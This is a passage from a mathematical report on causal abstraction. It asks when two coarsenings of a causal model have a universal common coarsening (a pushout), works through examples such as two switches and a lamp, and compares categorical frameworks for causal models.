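# Pushouts and Meets in Categories of Causal Models: When Two Causal Abstractions Have a Universal Common Coarsening

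## What would a universal common coarsening of two causal models be?

A causal model describes mathematically how a system behaves when left alone and how it would behave if someone intervened to force one part of it into a chosen state. The same system can usually be modelled at several levels of detail. For example, Beckers and Halpern (2018) note in *Abstracting Causal Models* that a political scientist might study an election voter by voter or through groups such as midwestern blue-collar workers. A causal abstraction is a map from a detailed model to a coarser one under which interventions have matching effects in both.

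Two people may coarsen the same detailed model in different ways, each keeping something the other discards. A common coarsening is a third model that both of theirs abstract to. There may be many, and the best one, if it exists, is the one that can be coarsened further to give any of the others. Category theorists call it a pushout. Pushouts of plain sets of states always exist and are easy to compute, but causal models are harder because a grouping of states that looks reasonable may not correspond to any causal model.

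### Two switches and a lamp

Two switches, A and B, control a lamp, L. All three are binary variables, 1 for on and 0 for off. Each switch is on with probability 1/2, independently of the other. The lamp lights when at least one switch is on, except that one time in ten a faulty relay makes it do the opposite. The causal graph has arrows from A to L and from B to L.

Written out with equations, this is a structural causal model, or SCM:

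- A = U₁
- B = U₂
- L = (A or B), flipped when U₃ = 1

A, B and L are the endogenous variables, which the model explains. The U's are exogenous variables that represent outside noise, and the model gives only their probabilities (1/2, 1/2 and 1/10 here). *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (Zennaro, 2022) reviews the definitions in use and identifies a minimum set of assumptions they share, including finitely many variables with finitely many values, one noise term for each variable, and a graph without cycles. When the noise terms are independent, as they are here, a probability table for each variable given its parents can replace the equations, giving a causal Bayesian network.

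An intervention do(X=x) replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves every other equation unchanged. This differs from observing that X = x. Without intervention, the lamp is lit 70% of the time, and seeing it lit raises the probability that at least one switch is on from 3/4 to 27/28. Wiring the lamp straight to a battery, which is do(L=1), leaves that probability at 3/4, because the lamp being lit then gives no information about the switches.

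We can coarsen this model by replacing the two switches with a single variable C, which equals 1 when at least one switch is on. The abstraction map, usually written τ, sends each detailed state (A, B, L) to the coarse state (C, L), so eight states become four. In the coarse model, C = 1 with probability 3/4, and the lamp copies C but flips with probability 1/10. A second map, ω, matches interventions, sending do(A=0, B=1) to do(C=1), do(A=0, B=0) to do(C=0), and do(L=1) to do(L=1).

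Interventional consistency is the demand that the two routes through the following square end at the same place.

```
intervention on (A, B, L)   ---- match, ω ---->   intervention on (C, L)
           |                                                |
     run the model                                    run the model
           |                                                |
           v                                                v
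distribution on (A, B, L)   --- coarsen, τ --->   distribution on (C, L)
```

Start at the top left with do(A=0, B=1). Going down first, the detailed model puts probability 0.9 on (0, 1, 1) and 0.1 on (0, 1, 0), and τ turns these into 0.9 on (C=1, L=1) and 0.1 on (C=1, L=0). Going right first, the intervention becomes do(C=1), and the coarse model then gives the same two numbers. Mathematicians say that the square commutes. In symbols, let P[i] be the distribution of the detailed model after intervention i and Q[j] that of the coarse model after intervention j. The requirement is

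Q[ω(i)] = τ(P[i]) for every allowed intervention i,

where τ(P[i]) gives each coarse state the total probability of the detailed states that τ sends there. This is the condition that Beckers and Halpern take over from earlier work by Rubenstein and colleagues, under the name exact transformation. They also ask that ω reach every allowed coarse intervention and that it respect inclusion, so that forcing more variables in the detailed model never corresponds to forcing fewer in the coarse one.

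The abstraction is consistent only if the list of allowed interventions omits do(A=0) with B left alone. After that intervention, C equals 1 with probability 1/2, and no intervention on the coarse model produces that probability, since do(C=0) gives 0, do(C=1) gives 1, and anything that leaves C alone gives 3/4. From here on, the allowed interventions for the lamp are those that set both switches together, those that set the lamp, combinations of these, and doing nothing. Such restrictions are ordinary in this literature. In a voting example, Beckers and Halpern replace 99 voters with the vote totals of three groups of 33 and allow interventions only on which of two advertisements the campaign runs. They call it critical that nobody may force an individual vote, because it is unclear what forcing voter 3 to vote yes would correspond to among the group totals.

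Some coarsenings fail under any reasonable restriction. Suppose we replace the switches A and B with a variable D that equals 1 when exactly one switch is on and 0 otherwise. Then do(A=0, B=0) and do(A=1, B=1) both correspond to do(D=0). The lamp is lit 10% of the time after the first intervention and 90% of the time after the second, so no single mechanism for the lamp given D=0 can produce both frequencies.

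### Grouping variables, grouping values

The step from (A, B, L) to (C, L) uses a variable partition and then a value partition. A variable partition groups the model's variables into blocks, each of which becomes one coarse variable. Here the blocks are {A, B} and {L}. A value partition groups the values of one variable into cells, each of which becomes one coarse value. Here it groups the four possible values of the block {A, B} into the cells {00} and {01, 10, 11}. D comes from the same variable partition and a worse value partition.

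*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) calls the blocks of variables intervariable clusters and the cells of values intravariable clusters. In one of its examples, a block contains the amounts of carbohydrate, fat and protein (c, f and p), and two settings share a cell whenever they have the same total calories, 4c + 9f + 4p. Such a cell is harmless if only total calories affect the outcome, but if fat has an effect of its own, the coarse variable has the same problem as D. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) notes more generally that clustering too many values together can lose information.

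Zennaro makes a related distinction between a structural layer, where an abstraction maps one graph to another, and a distributional layer, where it maps outcomes to outcomes. On the structural layer, a partition of the variables has its own graph. Madaleno, Pereira and Markham (2026), in *Coarsening Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models with Cycles*, draw an arrow from one block to another whenever some member of the first has an arrow to some member of the second, and accept the partition only if the resulting quotient graph has no cycles. On the distributional layer, any abstraction map τ, whether or not it respects blocks of variables, partitions the detailed model's states by grouping those it sends to the same place. Pushouts of sets deal with this kind of partition.

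### What "meet" means

Two partitions of the same set can be combined in two natural ways. The coarsest common refinement keeps two elements together only if both partitions do. The finest common coarsening puts two elements together whenever a chain of overlapping blocks connects them. In the lamp example, take the partitions {A, B} | {L} and {A} | {B, L} of the variables. Their coarsest common refinement leaves all three variables separate. Their finest common coarsening has one block, because the first partition groups A with B and the second groups B with L.

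Some authors use "meet" for the coarsest common refinement of two partitions and others use it for the finest common coarsening, because they order partitions differently. In any order, the meet of two things is the largest thing below both, and the join is the smallest thing above both. Madaleno and colleagues count finer partitions as smaller, so for them the meet is the coarsest common refinement and the join is the finest common coarsening. The older textbooks in effect do the same. *The Logic of Partitions* (2009) traces their convention to ordering equivalence relations by inclusion, where a coarser partition relates more pairs and so counts as larger. Ellerman's work on partition logic uses the reverse order, which puts finer partitions higher because they draw more distinctions. Svozil (2026) sets out this order in *The Logic of Partitions and Partition Logics* and notes that it swaps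 the two names. *Negation and Implication in Partition Logic* (2020) explicitly warns that what many textbooks call the lattice of partitions is the upside-down version.

The literature on common knowledge follows the second convention. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) describes a person's information as a partition of the possible states of the world, where the person learns only which cell contains the true state. An event is common knowledge between two people when both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Aumann shows that this happens exactly when the event contains the cell of the "meet" in which the true state lies, and a footnote explains the meet as the finest common coarsening. The proof uses reachability, where a state is reachable from the true one if a sequence of overlapping cells, taken alternately from the two partitions, leads to it.

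In Aumann's four-state example, such chains connect every state. The first person's cells are {α, β} and {γ, δ}, and the second person's are {α, β, γ} and {δ}. Each person can always rule out some states. But {α, β, γ} links α, β and γ, and {γ, δ} links γ to δ, so the finest common coarsening has a single cell, and only the event containing all four states can be common knowledge.

A reader who moves between causal abstraction and game theory can easily mistake a theorem about one construction for a theorem about the other. From here on, this report uses the clumsier but unambiguous phrases "coarsest common refinement" and "finest common coarsening" instead of "meet" and "join".

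### Spans and pushouts

A category consists of objects and arrows between them, called morphisms. An arrow from X to Y and an arrow from Y to Z compose to give an arrow from X to Z. Composition is associative, and each object has an identity arrow that leaves any arrow it is composed with unchanged. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (2024) gives this definition for non-specialists and then works in the category of sets and functions, the standard example.

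Causal models with interventionally consistent abstraction maps fit the pattern too. Suppose that τ and ω take a first model to a second, that τ′ and ω′ take the second to a third, and that R[k] is the third model's distribution after intervention k. Then

R[ω′(ω(i))] = τ′(Q[ω(i)]) = τ′(τ(P[i])),

so two commuting squares placed side by side make a larger commuting square, and an abstraction of an abstraction is again an abstraction. Frameworks differ over which models and maps they admit, and the answer to the main question will turn out to depend on that choice.

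A span is a pair of arrows out of one shared source, X ← S → Y. Write f for the arrow to X and g for the arrow to Y. A pushout of the span is an object P with an arrow from X and an arrow from Y that meets two conditions:

1. The two routes from S to P, through X and through Y, agree.
2. If T is any other object with arrows from X and from Y whose two routes from S agree, then exactly one arrow from P to T is compatible with all of them.

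A universal common coarsening of two causal abstractions is a pushout P of the span they form, in a category whose arrows are abstraction maps. The universal property determines P up to a renaming of its elements. Reversing all the arrows in this definition gives the pullback, which is a universal common source instead of a universal common target.

*Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (2018), a textbook of applied category theory, constructs the pushout for sets by treating X and Y as separate collections and linking f(s) to g(s) for each element s of the source. The elements of the pushout are the connected components of the resulting graph.

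In an example of the recipe with states 1 to 4, the map f merges 1 with 2, and the map g merges 2 with 3.

| State | Goes under f to | Goes under g to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2} | {1} |
| 2 | {1, 2} | {2, 3} |
| 3 | {3} | {2, 3} |
| 4 | {4} | {4} |

Each row links an element of X to an element of Y. The first three rows link {1, 2} to {1}, {1, 2} to {2, 3}, and {3} to {2, 3}, so these four elements form one component. The last row forms a second component. The pushout therefore has two elements, which correspond to {1, 2, 3} and {4} in the source.

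To check the universal property, let T be any common target. The map from the source to T through X sends 1 and 2 to the same element, because f merges them. The map through Y sends 2 and 3 to the same element, because g merges them. These two maps are equal, so 1, 2 and 3 all go to the same element of T. A compatible map from the pushout to T must send {1, 2, 3} to that element and {4} to the image of 4, so there is exactly one such map.

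Neither f nor g merges 1 with 3, yet every common coarsening has to. The first chapter of *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* calls this kind of surprise a generative effect. In its example, an observer, Alice, checks only whether the first of three points is connected to the last. The two points are not connected in either of two systems, but combining the systems' connections links them through the middle point. The book also has an infinite version, in which one map pairs the natural numbers as 0 with 1, 2 with 3 and so on, while the other leaves 0 alone and pairs 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on. Neither map merges more than two numbers at a time, but the pushout has a single element.

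So the finest common coarsening can be very coarse. A partition determines the answer to a yes-or-no question about the state if the states that give "yes" form a union of its cells. Svozil notes that, for finite sets, the finest common coarsening determines the answers to exactly those questions that each partition alone can settle. In one of his examples, the partitions of eight states are {12, 34, 56, 78} and {13, 24, 57, 68}, where 12 stands for the cell {1, 2}. They have no cell in common, but each determines whether the state is among the first four or the last four, and their finest common coarsening is {1234, 5678}.

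The lamp fits this description. Let one abstraction keep (C, L), as before, and let another keep both switches and drop the lamp, so that its states are the four settings of (A, B) and do(L=1) corresponds to doing nothing. The first can be used to answer questions about the lamp and about whether any switch is on. The second can be used to answer any question about the switches but none about the lamp. The only question they share is whether any switch is on, and the pushout of the two state maps is the two-valued C. In this case C is also a causal model, with a single variable that has probability 3/4 of being 1, and both abstractions map to it consistently. The construction on sets did not guarantee this, because it depends only on which states the two maps merge, not on the mechanisms.

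### A common coarsening and a universal one

Any two causal models have a trivial common coarsening, the model with one state. Every detailed state maps to that state, every intervention corresponds to doing nothing, and the only distribution on one state gives it probability 1, so every square commutes. We therefore learn nothing about two models from the fact that they have a common coarsening.

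Universality is a much stronger condition than being a common coarsening, and it can fail in more than one way. There may be two common coarsenings, neither a coarsening of the other, with no more detailed common coarsening that both factor through. Or a candidate may map to every other common coarsening, but to some of them in several ways, when the definition allows only one. The textbook's example of this second failure uses initial objects, which are objects with exactly one arrow to every object. A category with two objects and two parallel arrows from the first to the second has no initial object, because the first object has two arrows to the second and the second has none to the first.

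Neither failure occurs for sets. But if a framework admits only some groupings of states as causal models, it may not admit the pushout of the state sets. The admissible common coarsenings then have to be compared with one another. There may still be a best one, coarser than the pushout of the state sets, or there may be no best one.

### Why the two models need a shared source

So far, we have assumed that the two coarse models are both coarsenings of one detailed model. Without that assumption, even some of the simplest pairs of models have no best common coarsening. We show why here with a short argument from the definitions.

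Let the first model be a single fair binary variable X, and the second a single fair binary variable Y. Somebody may force either variable to either value. Two common coarsenings come to mind at once, both with a single fair binary variable Z:

- the straight matching, where Z copies X and Z copies Y, so that X=0 goes with Y=0;
- the crossed matching, where Z copies X and Z is the opposite of Y, so that X=0 goes with Y=1.

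Both matchings are interventionally consistent, since the variables are fair and each forced value has an obvious counterpart. Suppose a universal common coarsening U exists. The straight matching must factor through U and keeps the two values of X distinct, so U must keep them distinct too, and the same holds for Y. With no intervention, X and Y must both induce U's distribution, so their values map to the same two states of U. Each value of X therefore shares a state with exactly one value of Y. If X=0 shares a state with Y=0, the crossed matching cannot factor through U, because it sends those two values to different states. If X=0 shares a state with Y=1, the straight matching cannot factor through U for the same reason. Both cases contradict the universality of U.

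The disjoint union, the usual way to combine sets without a shared source, does not help here. It places the two sets side by side with nothing merged, and in the category of sets it is the pushout from the empty set, which always exists. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* gives it as a simple example of a pushout. For X and Y it has four states, more than either model has, so it is hardly a coarsening. It also fails interventional consistency even without an intervention. Consistency with X would require all the probability to be on one half, and consistency with Y would require it all to be on the other, but a model has only one distribution.

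Fair variables are a convenient case because nothing distinguishes their values. If X and Y each equal 1 with probability 0.3, the probabilities rule out the crossed matching, and the straight one is universal among the coarsenings whose maps reach every state. But the match depends on a numerical coincidence, since X might record rain in Bergen and Y a fault in a printer. If the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.4, only the maps that send everything to a single state remain.

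The probabilities in two coarse models don't determine how to identify their states, but a shared detailed model does, and the result depends on which detailed model they share and how they are derived from it. Suppose the detailed model is one fair binary variable W. If X and Y both copy W, the pushout of states is the straight matching. If X copies W and Y is the opposite of W, the pushout is the crossed matching. If the detailed model is instead two independent fair binary variables, and X copies the first and Y the second, then all four combinations occur. Each value of X is therefore linked to both values of Y, and the pushout has only one state. The two coarse models are the same in all three cases, so it makes little sense to speak of their universal common coarsening without specifying the span.

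Two partitions of one set already have a shared source, the set they partition, which is why "state 2" means the same thing in both. The source can seem unnecessary because their finest common coarsening can be computed without mentioning it. *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* points out a similar fact about ordered sets, where the pushout of a span from A to B and C is the smallest element above both B and C, whatever A is.

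A list of which states of X can occur together with which states of Y is enough to determine how the states merge, even if the source is not a full causal model. The set of listed pairs, with one map to X and another to Y, forms a span. To merge the causal models, we must also specify which interventions on X correspond to which interventions on Y.

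## What counts as a causal model and as a map in each categorical framework?

A pushout must have exactly one compatible arrow to every other common target, so before looking for a universal common coarsening, we have to settle which models are the objects, which maps are the arrows, and when two arrows are the same. For pushouts, the most important difference between frameworks is how much information a map includes. In some frameworks, a map is only a function from detailed states to coarse states. In others, it also includes what we will call a cluster assignment, which specifies the detailed variables that each coarse variable stands for.

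We can compare several of the frameworks on one example. Three binary variables form a chain A → B → C. A is a fair coin, B equals A with probability 0.9, and C equals B with probability 0.8. The coarse model keeps A and replaces B and C with their sum, E = B + C, so its graph is A → E. The chain determines the mechanism for E. For instance, E = 2 requires B = 1 and C = 1, which has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 when A = 1.

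| | E = 0 | E = 1 | E = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| A = 1 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.72 |

### Functions on states, with matched interventions

The commuting square in the previous section comes from the exact transformations in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein et al., 2017). The objects in this framework are SCMs with a probability distribution on the noise and a set of allowed interventions, partially ordered (usually by inclusion). The graph may have cycles, provided the equations have a unique solution with probability 1.

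A map is the pair (τ, ω) from that square. As Beckers and Halpern restate the definition, ω must reach every allowed coarse intervention, but τ need not reach every coarse state. One of the original applications replaces many variables with averages. Suppose each of m variables Yᵢ is a weighted sum of n variables Xⱼ plus noise, and every Xⱼ has the same total effect, a, on the Y's. Then the average of the Y's equals (an/m) times the average of the X's, plus averaged noise. The abstraction is exact if each allowed intervention sets all the X's, all the Y's, both groups or nothing.

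Two exact transformations are equal when they agree on both τ and ω, and τ does not always determine ω. Suppose that X and Y always equal 1 and that τ drops Y. Let the detailed list of interventions contain doing nothing, do(X=1) and do(X=1, Y=1), and let the coarse list contain doing nothing and do(X=1). Then ω can send the detailed do(X=1) either to the coarse do(X=1) or to doing nothing, which gives two different exact transformations with the same τ. Both choices preserve the probabilities and the order, and both cover the whole coarse list because ω sends do(X=1, Y=1) to the coarse do(X=1).

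Beckers and Halpern object that this freedom in ω can hide real differences between the interventions available at the two levels, and that a lucky choice of noise distribution can hide differences between mechanisms. An example of our own illustrates the second objection. In one model, X and U are independent fair coins, and Y equals X when U is 0 and 1 − X when U is 1. In the other, X and U are again fair coins, but Y equals U. Forcing X leaves Y fair in both models, so the identity map on states is an exact transformation from the first to the second. But in the first model, X determines Y once U is fixed. If we bias U so that it equals 1 with probability 10%, then Y = 1 in 10% of cases under do(X=0) and in 90% under do(X=1). The second model cannot reproduce this with any noise distribution, because its Y does not depend on X.

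The first repair, a uniform transformation, starts from deterministic models and requires that every distribution on the detailed noise have a matching distribution on the coarse noise. The second, a τ-abstraction, lets τ determine ω instead of leaving ω to be chosen. A detailed intervention matches a coarse one if τ maps the set of detailed states that agree with the first exactly onto the set of coarse states that agree with the second.

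In the chain, do(A=1) matches do(A=1), and do(B=1, C=0) matches do(E=1). The intervention do(B=1) has no match, because states with B = 1 have E equal to 1 or 2, and no coarse intervention restricts E to those two values. In the lamp model of the previous section, the rule matches do(A=0) with doing nothing, since C can still take either value. But no coarse intervention reproduces the effect of do(A=0), so the allowed list must still exclude it.

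Since ω is no longer specified separately, a τ-abstraction is determined by its function τ on states. A compatible map from detailed to coarse noise must also exist. In the chain, we can keep all three noise terms and compute E from A and two of them. A strong abstraction is a τ-abstraction in which the coarse model allows every intervention on its variables. A constructive abstraction is a strong abstraction whose τ splits into separate functions, one for each coarse variable, that act on disjoint blocks of detailed variables. The chain abstraction is constructive, with blocks {A} and {B, C} and functions a ↦ a and (b, c) ↦ b + c.

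### Maps that name their blocks

In Rischel's 2020 thesis, *The Category Theory of Causal Models*, the objects are causal models with finitely many variables, each with finitely many values. The maps, called α-abstractions, specify the blocks explicitly. Each map has three parts: a set R of relevant detailed variables, a function a from R onto the coarse variables, and, for each coarse variable, a function from the joint values of its block onto its own values. Variables outside R are dropped. In the chain, R contains all three variables, a sends B and C to E, and the function for E adds the values of B and C. Two α-abstractions are equal only if all three parts agree.

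For each pair of coarse variables, or of sets of them, intervening on the block of fine variables for one, observing the block for the other and then coarsening should give the same result as coarsening first and then intervening on the coarse variables. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) defines a category of finite interventional models in which the errors of individual maps bound the error of their composite. Exact abstraction is the case of zero error.

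*A Measure-Theoretic Axiomatisation of Causality* (Park et al., 2023) defines causal spaces, which also record blocks but use no graphs or equations. A causal space has a set of states with several components, a probability distribution P on the states, and a causal kernel K_S for every set S of components. K_S(ω, ·) is the distribution that results from forcing the components in S to their values in state ω. The two axioms are that forcing nothing gives P and that forced components keep their forced values.

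These axioms do not require the kernels for different sets S to come from one set of mechanisms. A causal space can have two components that each change when the other is forced, which no acyclic SCM allows. The causal space framework therefore leaves more candidates for a common coarsening than a framework restricted to acyclic graphs does.

*Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (Buchholz, Park and Schölkopf, 2024) defines a map between causal spaces as a pair (κ, ρ), where κ sends detailed states to coarse ones, possibly at random, and ρ sends detailed components to coarse components. For every set S of coarse components, forcing all the detailed components that ρ sends into S and then applying κ must give the same result as applying κ and then forcing S. The function ρ is a cluster assignment, which for the chain sends A to A and both B and C to E.

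### A causal model as a functor

The remaining frameworks separate a model's wiring from its probabilities. The probabilities live in a category whose objects are finite sets. An arrow f from X to Y is a table giving a probability f(y | x) for each x and y, where the probabilities for each x sum to 1. Arrows compose by summing over the intermediate value:

(g ∘ f)(z | x) = Σ_y g(z | y) f(y | x).

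Two tables can also act side by side, written f ⊗ g, on independent inputs. An arrow out of the one-element set I is a probability distribution. Every set has an arrow that copies a value and an arrow to I that discards it.

A Markov category is a category with this equipment in which running a process and discarding its output is the same as discarding its input. Other examples include plain functions between sets and random processes on continuous quantities, so a proof that holds for every Markov category covers all these cases.

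Copying also gives a definition of determinism. An arrow is deterministic if running it once and copying the output is the same as copying the input and running it on each copy. A fair coin toss fails this test because two copies of one toss always agree, while two separate tosses agree only half the time. When the arrows are probability tables, the deterministic ones are exactly the ordinary functions.

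We represent the wiring with a second category, built from the causal graph. Its objects are lists of variables. Each variable has one box, with the variable's parents as inputs and the variable itself as output. For the chain, the boxes are a, with output A and no inputs; b, from A to B; and c, from B to C. The arrows are all the diagrams we can make by connecting boxes and by copying and discarding wires. This is the free Markov category on the graph, where "free" means that two diagrams are equal only if the general rules for Markov categories make them equal.

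A functor is a map between categories that preserves composition. Here it must also preserve side-by-side placement, copying and discarding. Jacobs, Kissinger and Zanasi (2019) showed in *Causal Inference by String Diagram Surgery* that a causal Bayesian network is the same thing as a functor from its graph's category to the category of probability tables. We specify the functor by choosing a finite set for each variable and a table for each box, and these choices determine the tables for all larger diagrams. This is called functorial semantics, by analogy with assigning meanings to the sentences of a formal language.

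Interventions are operations on diagrams. To force B, we cut out box b and leave B as an open input:

```
no intervention:    [a]──●──[b]──●──[c]── C
                         │       │
                         A       B

B forced:           [a]── A      B ──[c]── C
```

The first diagram represents the joint distribution of A, B and C, and the second represents P(A, C | do(B)) as a function of the value of B.

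This construction tells us what a single model is. To compare two models we need maps between functors. Given functors F and G from the same category, a natural transformation τ consists of an arrow τ_X from F(X) to G(X) for every object X, such that for every arrow f from X to Y

τ_Y ∘ F(f) = G(f) ∘ τ_X.

This is also a commuting square, but a diagram of mechanisms replaces the earlier square's run of the whole model. If the equation holds for each box, it holds for every diagram built from boxes. The equation must also hold for copying, so every τ_X must be deterministic.

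A natural transformation needs two functors with the same source, but the chain and its coarse model have different graphs, so one graph's category must first be translated into the other's. The translation can go in either direction.

### From the detailed graph to the coarse one

*On the Equivalence of Causal Models* (Otsuka and Saigo, 2022) defines maps from detailed models to coarse ones. A graph homomorphism φ assigns detailed variables to clusters, which are the coarse variables, and sends arrows to arrows. It induces a functor Φ between the free categories on the two graphs. The coarse model F_H is a Φ-abstraction of the detailed model F_L if there is a natural transformation from F_L to F_H ∘ Φ.

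Englberger and Dhami (2025) point out in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* that it is unclear how such a map could merge variables. Their example merges an entire chain into one variable, but the same problem arises when we merge only B and C. Let φ send both to E, so that the arrow from B to C collapses to the identity on E. The transformation has one component from B to E and another from C to E, but none from the pair (B, C) to E, so it cannot compute B + C.

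A calculation confirms this. Naturality for box c requires that passing from B to C and then to E agree with passing from B to E directly. C can take either value whatever B is, so a deterministic map from C to E can satisfy this only by being constant, and then E would not vary. Random maps would not help either, because with A mapped to itself, the probability of E = 0 given C = 0 would have to exceed the probability of E = 0 given C = 1 by 0.64/0.48, which is more than 1.

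Englberger and Dhami also note that there is no corresponding graph homomorphism from the chain to A → C, the graph that remains when B is removed. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, similarly conclude that the definition suits equivalent models better than genuine abstractions.

### From the coarse graph to the detailed one

Englberger and Dhami reverse the translation. A model is a functor from the free Markov category on its graph to any fixed Markov category. Their Definition 3.1 makes F_H a causal abstraction of F_L if there exist

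1. a functor ι from the coarse graph's category to the detailed one's, which embeds the diagrams that use each box at most once;
2. a natural transformation τ from F_L ∘ ι to F_H with deterministic components.

Diagrams may not repeat a box, because using a box twice would mean running one mechanism twice with fresh noise, which no intervention on a causal model does.

For the chain, ι sends A to A and E to the pair B ⊗ C. It sends the coarse box from A to E to the diagram that feeds A into b, copies the result, and feeds one copy into c. The component τ_A is the identity, and τ_E adds b and c. Naturality for this box says

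τ_E ∘ P(B, C | A) = P(E | A) ∘ τ_A.

When A = 1, the pairs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) have probabilities 0.08, 0.02, 0.18 and 0.72. Adding the probabilities of (0,1) and (1,0) gives 0.08, 0.20 and 0.72, as in the coarse table. The abstraction that Φ could not handle works here because τ_E takes a whole block as its input.

On graphs, Englberger and Dhami allow two operations:

- Merging replaces two variables by one that inherits all their arrows.
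- Deletion removes a variable and draws arrows from all its parents to all its children. It is permitted only if the variable does not have arrows to two different variables.

The resulting graph must have no cycles. Merging B and C into E turns the chain into A → E, and deleting B turns it into A → C. We may not delete Z from the graph X ← Z → Y, because that would disconnect X and Y even though Z makes them correlated. According to their Proposition 3.1, a coarse graph can be reached by these operations exactly when a suitable ι exists.

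Their Theorem 3.1 then connects the definition to ordinary causal Bayesian networks. Suppose each coarse variable corresponds to a block of detailed variables, the blocks are disjoint, and each coarse value corresponds to a cell of the block's joint values. Call the coarse model consistent if, for all coarse variables X and Y,

P_L(cell of y | do(x)) = P_H(cell of y | do(cell of x)),

where x and y are detailed values of the two blocks. The theorem states that a coarse model is consistent in this sense exactly when it is a causal abstraction in the sense of Definition 3.1. (Englberger and Dhami also give a second definition, with the transformation reversed, which will matter when we combine partitions.)

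### A gap in the theorem

Lorenz and Tull found a mistake in this argument. The proof relies on each choice of inputs and outputs having only one diagram without repeated boxes, but the graph X → Y has two from X to Y. One is the box for Y, which represents P(Y | do(X)). The other discards the given X, draws a new X from X's own box and feeds that into the box for Y, so it gives the ordinary distribution of Y whatever value X was forced to take.

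We can repair the definition by keeping only the standard diagram for each intervention, which Lorenz and Tull call a network diagram, but the repaired definition no longer covers every consistent coarse model. They give a counterexample with a common cause that never varies. For example, suppose Z always equals 1, and X and Y both copy Z. The coarse model has X and Y with no arrow between them, each always equal to 1. Interventions on X and Y have the same effects in both models, since forcing X to 0 leaves Y at 1 in each. But ι has to translate the coarse box for X as "run Z, then X" and the coarse box for Y as "run Z, then Y". Side by side, these translations use the box for Z twice, while the detailed diagram runs Z once and copies the result, so the two diagrams have the same meaning only because Z is constant.

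The repaired definition adds a condition that depends only on the graph and the blocks. Each coarse variable is assigned the set of all detailed variables from which a directed path leads to the coarse variable's block without passing through the blocks of its coarse parents. Lorenz and Tull call the abstraction extra-simple if no two of these sets overlap. In the chain, the sets are {A} for A and {B, C} for E, so the condition holds. In the counterexample, they are {X, Z} and {Y, Z}, which share Z, so the condition fails.

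The condition depends on the rules of the diagrams. If we declare all mechanisms deterministic, running Z twice is the same as running it once and copying the output, and it is enough that no variable's collection overlaps another variable's block. The counterexample then becomes an admissible abstraction. Lorenz and Tull leave open whether all abstractions of practical interest are extra-simple. The difference matters for pushouts because two models may both have arrows to a common coarsening in one category but not in another.

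### Matching questions instead of mechanisms

Lorenz and Tull's own framework does not require a translation of every mechanism. An object is a model together with a list of queries, which are questions with specified inputs and outputs. "What is the distribution of A when E is forced?" is a query whose input is a value of E. An abstraction pairs each coarse query Q_H with at least one detailed query Q_L and supplies maps τ that reach every coarse value, such that

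Q_H ∘ τ = τ ∘ Q_L.

In a downward abstraction, a functor π sends each coarse query to a detailed one. In the chain, π sends E to the pair (B, C), so it sends the query about forcing E to the query about forcing B and C. The values that the variables are forced to take are left unspecified, so each coarse query needs only one detailed counterpart.

In an upward abstraction, a partial function ω sends detailed queries to coarse ones. This suits interventions that set particular values, because several detailed interventions can correspond to the same coarse one. For example, do(B=1, C=0) and do(B=0, C=1) both map to do(E=1). Lorenz and Tull show that filling in values turns a downward abstraction into an upward one. They regard the downward kind as more fundamental because most definitions in the literature arise from it this way.

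Constructive abstractions are the downward abstractions whose queries are about what happens when chosen sets of variables are forced, with inputs matched to inputs. A constructive abstraction is a pair (π, τ), so its blocks are explicit. If we drop the order condition and require τ to reach every coarse state, an exact transformation is an upward abstraction with only two types of data, "in" and "out". Its π records only that inputs go to inputs and outputs to outputs, so it contains no cluster assignment.

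Some abstractions have no blocks to record. Englberger and Dhami consider a two-dimensional space in which the concepts of interest lie along rotated axes. If A + B is one concept and A − B the other, changing the first while holding the second fixed changes both A and B. They present such cases as counterexamples to Beckers and Halpern's conjecture that, under minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. Lorenz and Tull still treat the conjecture as open. As they see it, the intuition behind it depends on allowing only interventions that set the original variables to fixed values, and moving along a rotated axis is a different kind of intervention.

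An appendix to their paper defines a category whose objects are the models. An arrow consists of a functor between query categories and a natural transformation, and two arrows are equal when both parts agree. Arrows point in the same direction as π, from the coarse model to the detailed one. This reverses the arrows in a span of abstractions, so a universal common coarsening is a pullback in this category instead of a pushout.

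### When are two maps the same?

Suppose we coarsen the chain by forgetting B, with the function (a, b, c) ↦ (a, c). The coarse graph is A → C, and C equals A with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. This function on states fits two cluster assignments, and both are consistent. In the first, the coarse C stands for C alone and B is dropped, so forcing the coarse C means forcing C. In the second, the coarse C stands for the block {B, C} and its value function ignores b, so forcing the coarse C means forcing B and C together.

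Putting B in a block with A is inconsistent because do(A=1, B=0) and do(A=1, B=1) would both match do(A=1), but C equals 1 with probability 0.2 after the first and 0.8 after the second.

There are two α-abstractions here, and two constructive abstractions in Lorenz and Tull's sense, but only one map if maps are just functions on states. Including cluster assignments in the maps can make uniqueness harder to achieve, because a function on states that factors in one way may then factor in several.

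Englberger and Dhami describe a category with causal models as objects and causal abstractions as arrows, but Definition 3.1 only requires that ι and τ exist. This leaves open whether an arrow is the pair (ι, τ), which includes its cluster assignment, or only the fact that such a pair exists. In the second case, there is at most one arrow from one model to another, so uniqueness is automatic.

Under the second reading, where arrows are bare facts, a model can be the pushout even when the two routes to it disagree. In the previous section's example, X copies the first of two independent fair coins and Y copies the second. A single fair coin Z is an abstraction of both X and Y, and any abstraction of both is an abstraction of Z, because Z is a relabelled X. Z would therefore be the pushout, although the two routes from the detailed model to Z disagree half of the time. The pushout of the states,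 by contrast, has only one element. We therefore take an arrow in Englberger and Dhami's category to be the pair (ι, τ) from here on.

The table compares all the frameworks except topos causal models, which are discussed in the next section. Two maps are equal when they agree on every part listed in the "Map" column.

| Framework | Objects | Map | Interventions | Does a map carry its cluster assignment? |
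|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubenstein and colleagues, exact transformation | SCMs with noise distributions and ordered interventions | τ on states, ω on interventions | ω matches them and preserves their order | No |
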